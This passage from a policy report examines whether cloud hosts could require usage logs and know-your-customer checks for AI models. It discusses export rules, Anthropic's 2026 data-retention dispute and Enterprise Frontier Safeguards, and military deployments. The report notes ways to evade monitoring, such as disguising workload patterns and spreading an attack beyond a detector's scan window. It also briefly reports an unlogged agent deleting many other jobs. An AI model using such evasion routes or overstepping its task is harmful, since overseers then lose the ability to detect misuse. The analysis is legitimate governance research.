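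Under this scheme, the host uses the number of chip hours, the type of chip, the kind of cluster and the way the chips connect, which it generally knows from the order. It never has to look at a customer's code or data. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, since training and answering queries can both need a great deal of computing. They leave the regulation of queries to later work, although a secret user would be most active in running queries.

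*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea with the four roles that Ansari cites. As a securer, a host protects a developer's models from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about who uses its machines and how much. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and some of their claims about what they are running. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules. The host would keep most records to itself and pass information to a regulator when it found a violation or the law required disclosure.

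They also go further than Egan and Heim in describing what a host can learn without reading content. They base their findings on published privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Does the host already collect it? | Could the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of machine and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
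| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some hosts do | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| Code, data and model settings | No | Not applicable |

Heim and colleagues think these measurements would probably let a host distinguish large-scale training from large-scale answering of queries. They cite earlier research in which software trained on records of more than 3,000 workloads sorted AI tasks by type of model with 95% accuracy. But the earlier researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, under tidier conditions than a commercial data centre would offer. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers could also change the pattern of their work to hide what they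 were doing.

Even a perfect classifier would not show which model was running or what somebody had asked it. To find out, the host would need to see the customer's code or data, or the customer would have to prove it through confidential computing. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, but conclude that hosts can't currently refuse to run a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

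That conclusion applies to rented machines. In a managed model service, a host can already refuse a particular model, as Bedrock does. But Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, so their scheme largely omits the arrangement in which a host sees the most. It does cover companies that use their own data centres, so a developer can't avoid the scheme by calling its use internal.

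### The cloud identification rule that stalled

The US government tried to impose know-your-customer rules on cloud companies before either proposal appeared. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. He was concerned that foreign hackers could rent American servers under false names, launch an attack from them and disappear before investigators arrived.

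Commerce took three years to publish a proposal. In the meantime, President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty for cloud companies to report foreigners who used their machines to train very large models. The January 2024 proposal combined the two. According to Heim and colleagues, it would have required:

- US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run identification programmes and verify all their foreign customers and those customers' owners;
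- a report to Commerce when a foreign customer trained a model above a threshold, set at 10^26 calculations in Biden's order;
- cloud companies to block or limit an account, or a whole country, if Commerce found a pattern of using US cloud services for malicious hacking.

The proposal did not cover American customers, and developers in the US were to report their own training runs. Heim and colleagues wanted hosts to identify large domestic customers too, and to check what those customers reported. They also noted that the proposal did not let the government stop a foreigner from training a model that might later cause harm.

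The objections centred on the first requirement. In 2023 the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president, had already criticised checks on every foreign customer. It thought they would do little to stop hackers, intrude on privacy and put American cloud companies at a disadvantage. Its doubt that the checks would stop hackers was reasonable, since a hacker with a stolen identity and credit card may pass a routine check. A host also can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

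Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. Trump's own 2021 order remained in force, but the proposal seems to have gone no further.

The government came back to the question through export controls, which restrict what American companies may sell abroad and are administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, changed how BIS reviews applications to export certain chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, one factor is whether the buyer's own KYC procedures would prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

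### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced American chip may still be able to rent one in another country. BIS (2026) released a rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in mid-November to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while the government collects comments.

A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Macau and 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

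TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750.

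This threshold covers much smaller customers than the 2024 proposal's reporting duty did. Running at a third of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about twelve years to perform 10^26 calculations.

Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to an Irish company, which uses them to train a model for a client in Shanghai. The Irish company is not from a restricted country, but its client is, and 1,000 chips amount to nearly 16 million TPP. A supplier that knows about the arrangement needs a licence before it sends the data centre more chips. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule also covers a customer that merely provides models to a restricted company.

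The supplier must obtain enough information about how the data centre screens its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this, BIS treats the gap as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt or get a licence before shipping. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks.

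Chips already installed can also fall under the rule. If the Norwegian data centre had no restricted customers when it bought its chips but signs a large one in 2027, the change of use counts as a transfer that needs authorisation, even though no chip has moved. Operators must add up the computing they provide across linked sites that share work, so a customer can't stay below the threshold by spreading its use over several buildings on the same network.

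| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | The grace period for chips already in transit ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving restricted companies on this scale must have a licence to continue |

Operators must hold a licence by the February deadline; applying by then is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that this part of the rule does not define "significant volume of compute power". It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the compute power it provides to separate restricted customers.

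BIS added a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but the exporter must file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

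One exemption covers computing used only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, provided that the supplier tells BIS who the customer is, how much computing it gets and what checks the supplier made. A system that generates text or images doesn't qualify. A host that can't see its customers' work would have to rely mainly on their word about how they use the chips. Katten warns that the rule's preamble seems to give recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

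The rule has worldwide scope, but it appears not to cover chips in American data centres, because export law concerns goods sent abroad or changes in how they are used there. It would therefore not apply to an American developer using its own model in Virginia.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips affected, now has a legal reason to question the data centres that buy them. The Vanguard USA mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer that the US government reportedly wanted to put on a list of restricted companies. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had looked into Megaspeed and found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. Even if that was right, a Chinese company could have been using the chips remotely while they stayed where Nvidia expected them to be.

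### Knowing the customer and knowing the use

KYC records identify the customer, whereas a usage log records what the customer did. The export rule falls between the two because it requires a seller to find out who benefits from the computing.

| | Banking KYC | November 2026 rule | Logging condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the gatekeeper must establish | Who the customer is | Whether the computing is for a restricted company | That every use has a log entry |
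| When it must check | When the account opens, with monitoring afterwards | Before a shipment, and when the use changes | At every query, or continuously |
| What happens if information is missing | The bank refuses the customer or closes the account | The law presumes a forbidden use, so the seller needs a licence | The host refuses to run the model or supply the machines |
| Independent evidence | Passports and company registers | Company registers and ownership records | Little, where the developer's software writes the log |

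Identity checks would not have stopped the secret uses described at the start of this report. Anthropic is well known, and a ministry can prove its identity more easily than any start-up. Under the US banking definition, the owners a company must name include anyone with substantial control over it. A developer's chief executive would therefore be named, with valid identification, and the host would approve the account that the chief executive later used in secret.

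KYC would still be useful with a usage log. A careful plotter might well open accounts through a shell company, and a log entry that names that company is of little help to an investigator. Identity checks would link those accounts to real people, although a check on a company doesn't reveal which employee typed a prompt.

Banks also monitor payments, which is closer to logging. A bank knows who sent how much to whom because it makes the payment itself, and a host that runs a managed model service is in much the same position. A host that rents out a cluster is more like a bank renting out safe-deposit boxes, whose contents it never sees. Bank regulators can require good payment records because banks already have the information, but a host that rents out machines would first have to obtain the usage data.

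The know-your-customer practice of refusing by default would also suit usage logs. Under the November rule, a data centre that won't answer questions is treated as if it had given the wrong answer. A host could similarly treat machine time that a developer's log doesn't explain as unlogged use. The developer, which has the evidence, would then have to account for that time, and the host wouldn't have to prove that anything improper had happened. But while a person either has a valid passport or doesn't, even an honest log leaves some machine time unexplained, so the host would have to tolerate some gap.

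A bank that refuses to deal with careless banks also affects customers it has never met. Chip makers could similarly refuse to supply hosts that don't require logs, so that small hosts would have to require them too. This would help stop developers from avoiding the requirement by renting a few machines from a less demanding supplier. The November rule is already changing contracts along these lines. Katten advises data centres to prohibit resale to restricted companies and to reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some customers may have to change the terms they offer their own customers. An audit right written for export law would give a host a contractual basis for asking a customer for records, but wouldn't entitle it to inspect prompts.

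The export threshold is too high for a logging condition. Export officials can ignore a customer with 200 chips because their main concern is large-scale computing, especially training. But the thousand plotting agents in the earlier example would need only a fifteenth of the November threshold. A logging condition would have to cover very small amounts of computing, which would bring in many more customers and add much more of the burden that led banks to drop whole classes of client.

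Banks also have supervisors who inspect how they check customers and fine them for failures. Heim and colleagues think hosts would need supervisors too. They worry most about hosts that have a close financial partnership with a developer, because both companies gain if the developer moves fast and the host reports nothing. They suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and possibly a licence to operate. A host that voluntarily imposed a logging condition would have no such supervisor.

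### Has any host required KYC without being made to?

Hosts have sometimes asked who their customers were when no law required it, but the clearest cases involve access to models rather than the rental of machines. When Microsoft put OpenAI's models on general sale through Azure in January 2023, it required customers to apply, describe their intended use and wait for approval. Microsoft presented this as part of its commitment to responsible AI, though it also lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. It has since dropped the application for most of the models.

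Developers have also screened customers voluntarily. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking business customers for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through its API. That September Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, including China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic gave legal risk as one of its reasons, so its ban is a weaker example of voluntary KYC than OpenAI's document check.

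The evidence is thinner for rented machines. In 2023, Egan and Heim found that US cloud companies had no obligation to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing. They thought hosts might already check large orders, but those checks would have been meant to ensure payment. Microsoft publicly called for KYC that year, but as a rule for the whole industry, including its rivals. There is no well-documented case of a host refusing to rent AI chips to unidentified customers for reasons other than a law, a legal risk or the risk of not being paid.

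Banks are a partial exception. In 2000 a group of large international banks, now called the Wolfsberg Group, agreed on common standards for checking wealthy private clients that went beyond what some of their home countries required. They did so after scandals over money that relatives and associates of the Nigerian dictator Sani Abacha had deposited with major banks, while regulators were investigating. The banks acted before a new law forced them to, but they had good reason to expect one.

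## Does a logging condition pay the host that imposes it?

A host that is alone in requiring logging risks losing customers to hosts that don't. The best evidence of how large that risk is comes from the second half of 2026, after Anthropic required 30-day retention for its strongest models on every cloud that sold them. Anthropic made the rule and the hosts applied it, so the episode is better evidence about customers than about hosts acting alone.

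### The 2026 dispute over retention

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with the retention rule attached. It promised to delete the text after 30 days in almost all cases and not to train models on it. Anthropic could keep text for up to two years if its classifiers flagged it as breaking its usage policy, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the rule overrode zero data retention agreements, so a bank that had negotiated one had to give it up for any work it did with Fable 5.

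Microsoft was selling Fable 5 through Foundry, but by 10 June it had limited its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the retention terms. Okemwa reports in *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* that Microsoft worried staff would type in customer data or company details, which a rival could see if Anthropic's safety systems flagged the text. Microsoft may have had other motives, since it was also ending its employees' licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on 30 June, reportedly to move them to its own GitHub Copilot.

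Regulated firms had a more practical objection. Help Net Security explains that many accepted the security argument, but using Fable 5 would have made Anthropic another company they trusted with their data. They would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material. Securosis told Bedrock customers to see their lawyers that day because they would need to reassess the legal basis for every task they gave the new models.

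*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions to Anthropic. None of these accounts includes an estimate of the lost sales.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report, published on 14 August, in which Anthropic said it expected its logging rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Anthropic kept the rule because it considered the data essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

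OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, did not follow. On 19 August it confirmed that eligible business customers could keep zero data retention on its most advanced models, and previewed Private Safety Processing, its system for spotting misuse without staff reading the text. It did not name Anthropic but noted that some recent frontier models came with a retention requirement that conflicted with many organisations' duties.

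A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would let business customers hold the 30 days of data themselves. Anthropic had been working on this for months with customers in highly regulated industries, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. OpenAI's offer therefore can't have started the work but may have sped it up.

Anthropic announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define what a bank would need. Help Net Security notes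 that Anthropic consulted a self-selected group of large buyers and did not survey the market.

Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, so the rule had lasted 84 days for them. The June policy stayed in force for non-enterprise subscribers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic opened the system as a public beta on 23 November, days after what Metz calls the largest initial public offering in history.

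### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a bank uses Claude Fable through Bedrock, and one of its programmers sets an AI agent to work on the bank's software.

1. Bedrock runs the model and returns the answers. It moves the prompts and answers into the bank's own Amazon storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies.
2. The text stays there for 30 days. The bank encrypts it with its own key and decides which of its staff may open it.
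3. From time to time, detection software written by Anthropic and run by Amazon scans the stored text. It looks for patterns across many requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen login details, or an agent that goes beyond its instructions.
4. If the software finds a pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, lists the contents: the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts. The alert contains no prompts or answers.
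5. The bank's security team looks up those transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert, but can't open the transcripts.

Who runs the scan depends on where the customer buys Claude. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the cloud provider runs it on Bedrock and on Google's own service, where the data never leaves that provider's systems. Anthropic presumably runs the scan on its own endpoints.

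| Where the customer buys Claude | Who runs the scan | Where the text is stored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, sold directly by Anthropic | Anthropic | The customer's account at Amazon or Google |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | The customer's cloud account |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | The customer's Amazon account |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | The customer's Google account |
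| Microsoft Foundry | Not available in the November beta | Not available in the November beta |

Customers can separately choose to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. None of these options changes the model's behaviour or price.

The privacy measures protect the text from human readers but not from software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the detection program has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. It is also uncertain how well the program detects slow attacks. Anthropic says the scan covers a "rolling window" of traffic but doesn't give its length, and Metz reports that Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its strongest models, described "occasional 15-minute scans". An attacker who knew the window's length could spread the steps of an attack over a longer period.

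For the bank, this is arguably better than the June arrangement. If a thief steals the programmer's access key, the scan can detect the odd pattern, and the people who receive the alert know what normal use looks like. The same applies to a dishonest employee, unless he is on the security team.

Suppose the customer is a ministry and the person to worry about is the minister. The ministry holds the text and the key, and its staff receive the Safety Cases and decide what to tell Anthropic. A minister who can give orders to the security team can probably prevent an investigation.

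Anthropic would still learn that the software had found a certain type of harm in the ministry's account. AWS's published terms for Bedrock also let it ask a customer for information about a possible violation and suspend one that doesn't reply. But the scan looks mainly for cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials. A minister who used Claude to rank civil servants by loyalty, or to draft decrees for a state of emergency, might never be flagged.

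The text might also be gone by the time anyone asked for it. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if a customer deletes its files early or withdraws the key. If the host sent a hash of each exchange to an outside log, an investigator could at least prove a deletion, but the published descriptions include no such step. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards therefore keeps a record and a scan but gives up having an independent party hold the record. Independent custody matters little when the customer is a bank worried about thieves, but it provides most of a log's value when the customer is under suspicion.

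### What a host stands to lose

The most direct cost is lost customers. The refusals in June included one from Microsoft, which knew the product well. But a host loses less than a developer when a customer refuses a model. A hospital that turned down Fable 5 on Bedrock could use Claude Opus 4.8 or another company's model from the same catalogue, and Amazon would still be paid. A host that logged every model in its catalogue would have no unlogged alternative to offer.

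Privacy is also part of what hosts sell. AWS advertises on its Bedrock security page that the service "never shares your data with model providers". That was not true for Fable 5 in June. Securosis argued that Bedrock's entire value was as a neutral party between companies and developers, and that without that role it was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

Customers go to some trouble to keep retention off. *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization*, an article on Amazon's customer forum, AWS re:Post, gives administrators four ways to do this and estimates monthly costs for organisations with 50 to 100 accounts. A policy that forbids changes isn't enough, because new accounts start with no setting chosen, so each account has to be set to `none` first.

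By September, Amazon had switched to keeping the records itself, which restored much of this selling point. A company that already trusted Amazon with its data no longer had to trust Anthropic too. This suggests that many customers objected less to the log itself than to who held it.

Holding sensitive text also exposes the holder to legal demands. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court in 2025 ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI told customers with zero data retention that the order did not affect them, because it had never kept their data. Securosis raised a related concern for Europeans, that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Moving the log from Anthropic to Amazon doesn't address this concern, since both companies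 are American.

Customer-held logs would reduce the host's exposure, though it isn't clear by how much. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had addressed whether a court could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

Rivals with looser terms increase all these costs. OpenAI's offer in August gave unhappy customers an alternative. Under the 23 November version of its terms, however, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may include prompts and answers. Customers need its approval for zero data retention. OpenAI may withdraw that approval for particular customers and models with written notice, and in cases of severe risk its staff may then read what its classifiers flag. A bank that left Anthropic to avoid logging could therefore later have its usage logged by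 OpenAI.

### What a host stands to gain

The host's biggest gain is access to the model. Anthropic would not let a host serve Fable 5 to ordinary customers without data retention, so a host that refused the condition could not have sold them the model while its rivals did. Amazon was eager to offer it. According to Securosis, AWS published its own launch post within minutes of Anthropic's announcement, before it had published guidance on how administrators could block the data sharing. However, a host gets this benefit only when a developer demands the condition, not when the host imposes one on its own initiative.

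Logs also help catch people who use stolen access keys, which customers want as well. Attackers who steal a company's key can run up its bill or use the model against the company's systems. Each request looks ordinary, so the theft shows up only in the pattern across requests. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had seen such attacks on its customers and had caught several only by looking across many requests over time.

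Account theft also costs the seller money. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* describes malware that copied users' login sessions. Anthropic cancelled the sessions, removed the saved payment methods and refunded the extra charges. The savings from catching such thefts sooner are unknown, and they would have to be large to outweigh losing a few banks as customers.

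Nobody has yet shown that the June rule itself prevented serious misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found malicious use of the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, but none of Fable or Mythos. Factors other than retention could explain this difference. Anthropic points to safeguards that make Fable and Mythos much less able to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Fable had also been on sale for less than three months, and Mythos went only to approved partners.

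Records can protect whoever keeps them when something goes wrong, as an incident in Anthropic's risk report illustrates. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrong setting left contractors who rate Claude's answers without the filters that block dangerous biology content. It also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. The incident involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could search them afterwards. It found 62 suspicious transcripts, excluding deliberate safety tests, and none were worrying on closer reading.

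In the other incident, an Anthropic employee whose use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers, and one of the agents it started deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

A log can help a host that is questioned by a regulator or sued by a victim, but it can also prove that the host missed a warning. Hosts already use their contracts to pass much of the responsibility to customers. AWS makes customers responsible for what they and their users type into Bedrock, and OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. Protection from liability is a plausible benefit of logging, but there is no clear evidence that it has persuaded a host to log.

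The host earns little from storing the logs. Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and moving the data. Turow expects these fees to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage, and the earlier estimate of storage costs supports him.

### Two hosts and one choice

A simple game shows why the effect of these incentives depends on who imposes the rule. Suppose Host A and Host B sell the same model, and their customers are worth 100 units of profit a year. Customers worth 70 don't mind logging and split evenly between the hosts. Customers worth 30 object to it, and split evenly if neither host logs. If only one host logs, they all go to the other. If both log, customers worth 20 put up with it and those worth 10 stop buying. A host that logs also saves 6 by catching thieves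 and fraudsters.

The profits below are illustrative, and every number is invented. Each cell gives Host A's profit first.

| | Host B logs | Host B doesn't log |
|---|---|---|
| Host A logs | 51, 51 | 41, 65 |
| Host A doesn't log | 65, 41 | 50, 50 |

Both hosts would earn slightly more if both logged (51 each) than if neither did (50 each). But if Host A drops its log, it wins all the objecting customers and its profit rises to 65, while Host B's falls to 41. Host B then drops its log too, which returns both to 50. Mutual logging would last without outside help only if each host saved more than 20 by catching thieves, instead of 6.

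Now suppose the developer supplies only hosts that log. A host that doesn't log earns nothing from the model, while one that does earns 51 if its rival also logs and 96 if its rival doesn't. Each host now earns more by logging, whatever its rival does.

The rule can still fail if a second developer sells a comparable model without a log, because the objecting customers switch to that model. Hosts that sell both models lose little. Each earns 35 from the logged model, 15 from the other and 6 from catching thieves, for a total of 56. The developer that required the log, however, loses 30% of its customers. No single company can prevent this switching, but a law covering every developer and host would.

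The events of 2026 fit this version fairly well. All three clouds accepted Anthropic's condition for the Covered Models, and none won exclusive business by offering Fable 5 without logging. The pressure fell on Anthropic, as it had predicted in its risk report, and grew when OpenAI kept its zero-retention offer.

Anthropic then found another choice, customer-held logs, that isn't in the table. If these logs bring back all the objecting customers and still save 4 of the 6 units, each host earns 54, more than when both log or neither does. Customers get their privacy, and the developer can still catch most thieves. The game doesn't count the public's loss of a record that the customer doesn't control.

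Google still has customers for OpenAI's models although it logs their use more strictly than Amazon does, which fits the table badly. The table assumes that every objecting customer switches hosts at once, but moving a company's work from one cloud to another is slow and expensive. Suppose instead that each host has 15 units of objecting customers, and only 4 would leave if it logged. A host that logs alone would lose 4 and save 6, so it would earn 52 instead of 50. Its rival would take those 4 and earn 54. Neither would gain by changing its policy, so one host would keep logging and the other would not.

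These numbers are also invented, and OpenAI may have agreed to different terms with each company. Still, a host that introduced logging on its own might lose fewer customers than the dispute over Fable 5 suggests, particularly if it kept the records itself and already stored its customers' data. The banks and law firms that complained most would be the most likely to leave, and the host would probably exempt them first.

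## Would the condition bind governments and the hosts themselves?

A host could probably get a government to keep a usage log, but the government would decide who may read it. The host's own staff would be even harder to cover, because no outside company controls a host's access to its own machines. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about secret use by officials and company insiders.

### Clouds cut off from the internet

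Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell the US government computing that is separate from what they sell other customers. The least isolated form is a region for government customers, such as AWS GovCloud or Azure Government, which is run by screened staff in the United States and still connects to the internet. Amazon and Microsoft also run air-gapped regions for secret and top-secret work, which have no connection to the public internet. Google's air-gapped product is a set of machines that can sit in the customer's own building, and the customer or a contractor can operate it instead of Google.

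Logging tools can work behind an air gap much as they do elsewhere, but the records stay on the classified network. The host's cleared staff may be able to see some of them, but sending a copy to an outside auditor without permission would probably be a crime. If a contractor runs Google's machines in a ministry's building, Google may have no log.

Governments log activity on their own systems. In 2021 the White House budget office told US civilian agencies to keep many kinds of system log for 30 months, mainly so that investigators can trace hackers. The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog with a right to see the department's records, is a natural reader of logs from military networks. But the law lets the Secretary of Defense stop an inquiry into sensitive operations, as long as Congress is told. President Trump also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January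 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Logs held by the government are therefore more likely to expose misuse of a model by a colonel than by the secretary.

### What the military's suppliers can see

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, which the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February 2026 amendment. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this proves little because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

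OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name, describes a cloud-only service in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety classifiers and some of its cleared staff stay involved. OpenAI claims that it can "independently verify" that the military does not cross three lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. If this is accurate, a supplier already monitors classified use of a frontier model, so a military customer will accept at least some monitoring.

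It is less clear that OpenAI's monitoring leaves a record. OpenAI does not say whether or where the classifiers store anything, or whom a cleared researcher could tell about a breach. The contract also allows "all lawful purposes", and whether a use is lawful often depends on facts that are not in the prompt, such as whether a court approved the surveillance. Tech Policy Press argues that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance legal. On 2 March, OpenAI added wording that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

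Anthropic described almost the opposite arrangement. In June 2024 it announced that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified US networks, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis Harris and Cho wrote for Congress. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that by February 2026 the military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation.

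But Anthropic could not see any of this. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business, told a court that Anthropic cannot access what military users type into Claude. Anthropic could update the model only if both the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, approved, according to a WIRED report republished by AI News (2026). Anthropic later told an appeals court that it could neither monitor nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). At a hearing, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter a deployed model (S&P Global).

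Anthropic had a motive to stress that it was powerless, since the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage operations. Still, the statement was sworn, and it fits what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg. When asked whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

Because Amazon approves updates, it could in theory refuse to load the next version of a model until the military agreed to log its use. The military could keep the old version, but it would fall further behind each time a new model came out. There is no public sign that Amazon has tried this, and its approval may be a purely technical step.

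Google is both developer and host, so it could in principle see more. Its classified agreement allows use for any lawful government purpose and gives Google no right to veto operational decisions, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, which relies on a report in The Information. Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google said the agreement provides access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", on industry-standard terms. That description does not make clear whether Google's staff can see the queries.

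In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged the company to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Their main argument, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, was that Google can't monitor how the military uses its AI on air-gapped networks, so trust is the only safeguard. They also pointed to a Pentagon policy against outside bodies imposing controls on its AI systems. The signatories opposed the deal, and few of them would have known its technical details, but their description matches Anthropic's experience.

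### The cost of objecting

The Pentagon now has several suppliers to choose from. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection to use their technology on classified networks. Oracle joined later. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* reports that the agreements cover "lawful operational use" on networks at impact levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for some of its most sensitive systems. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had sought several providers after one partner would not work on the Pentagon's terms, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

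The same is true of everyday office work. On 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). If one supplier insisted on a log that outsiders could read, the Pentagon could move its work to another.

Michael meant Anthropic, which had wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of military contracts. Anthropic sued over both designations, and in August a California court ruled that one was unlawful and retaliatory.

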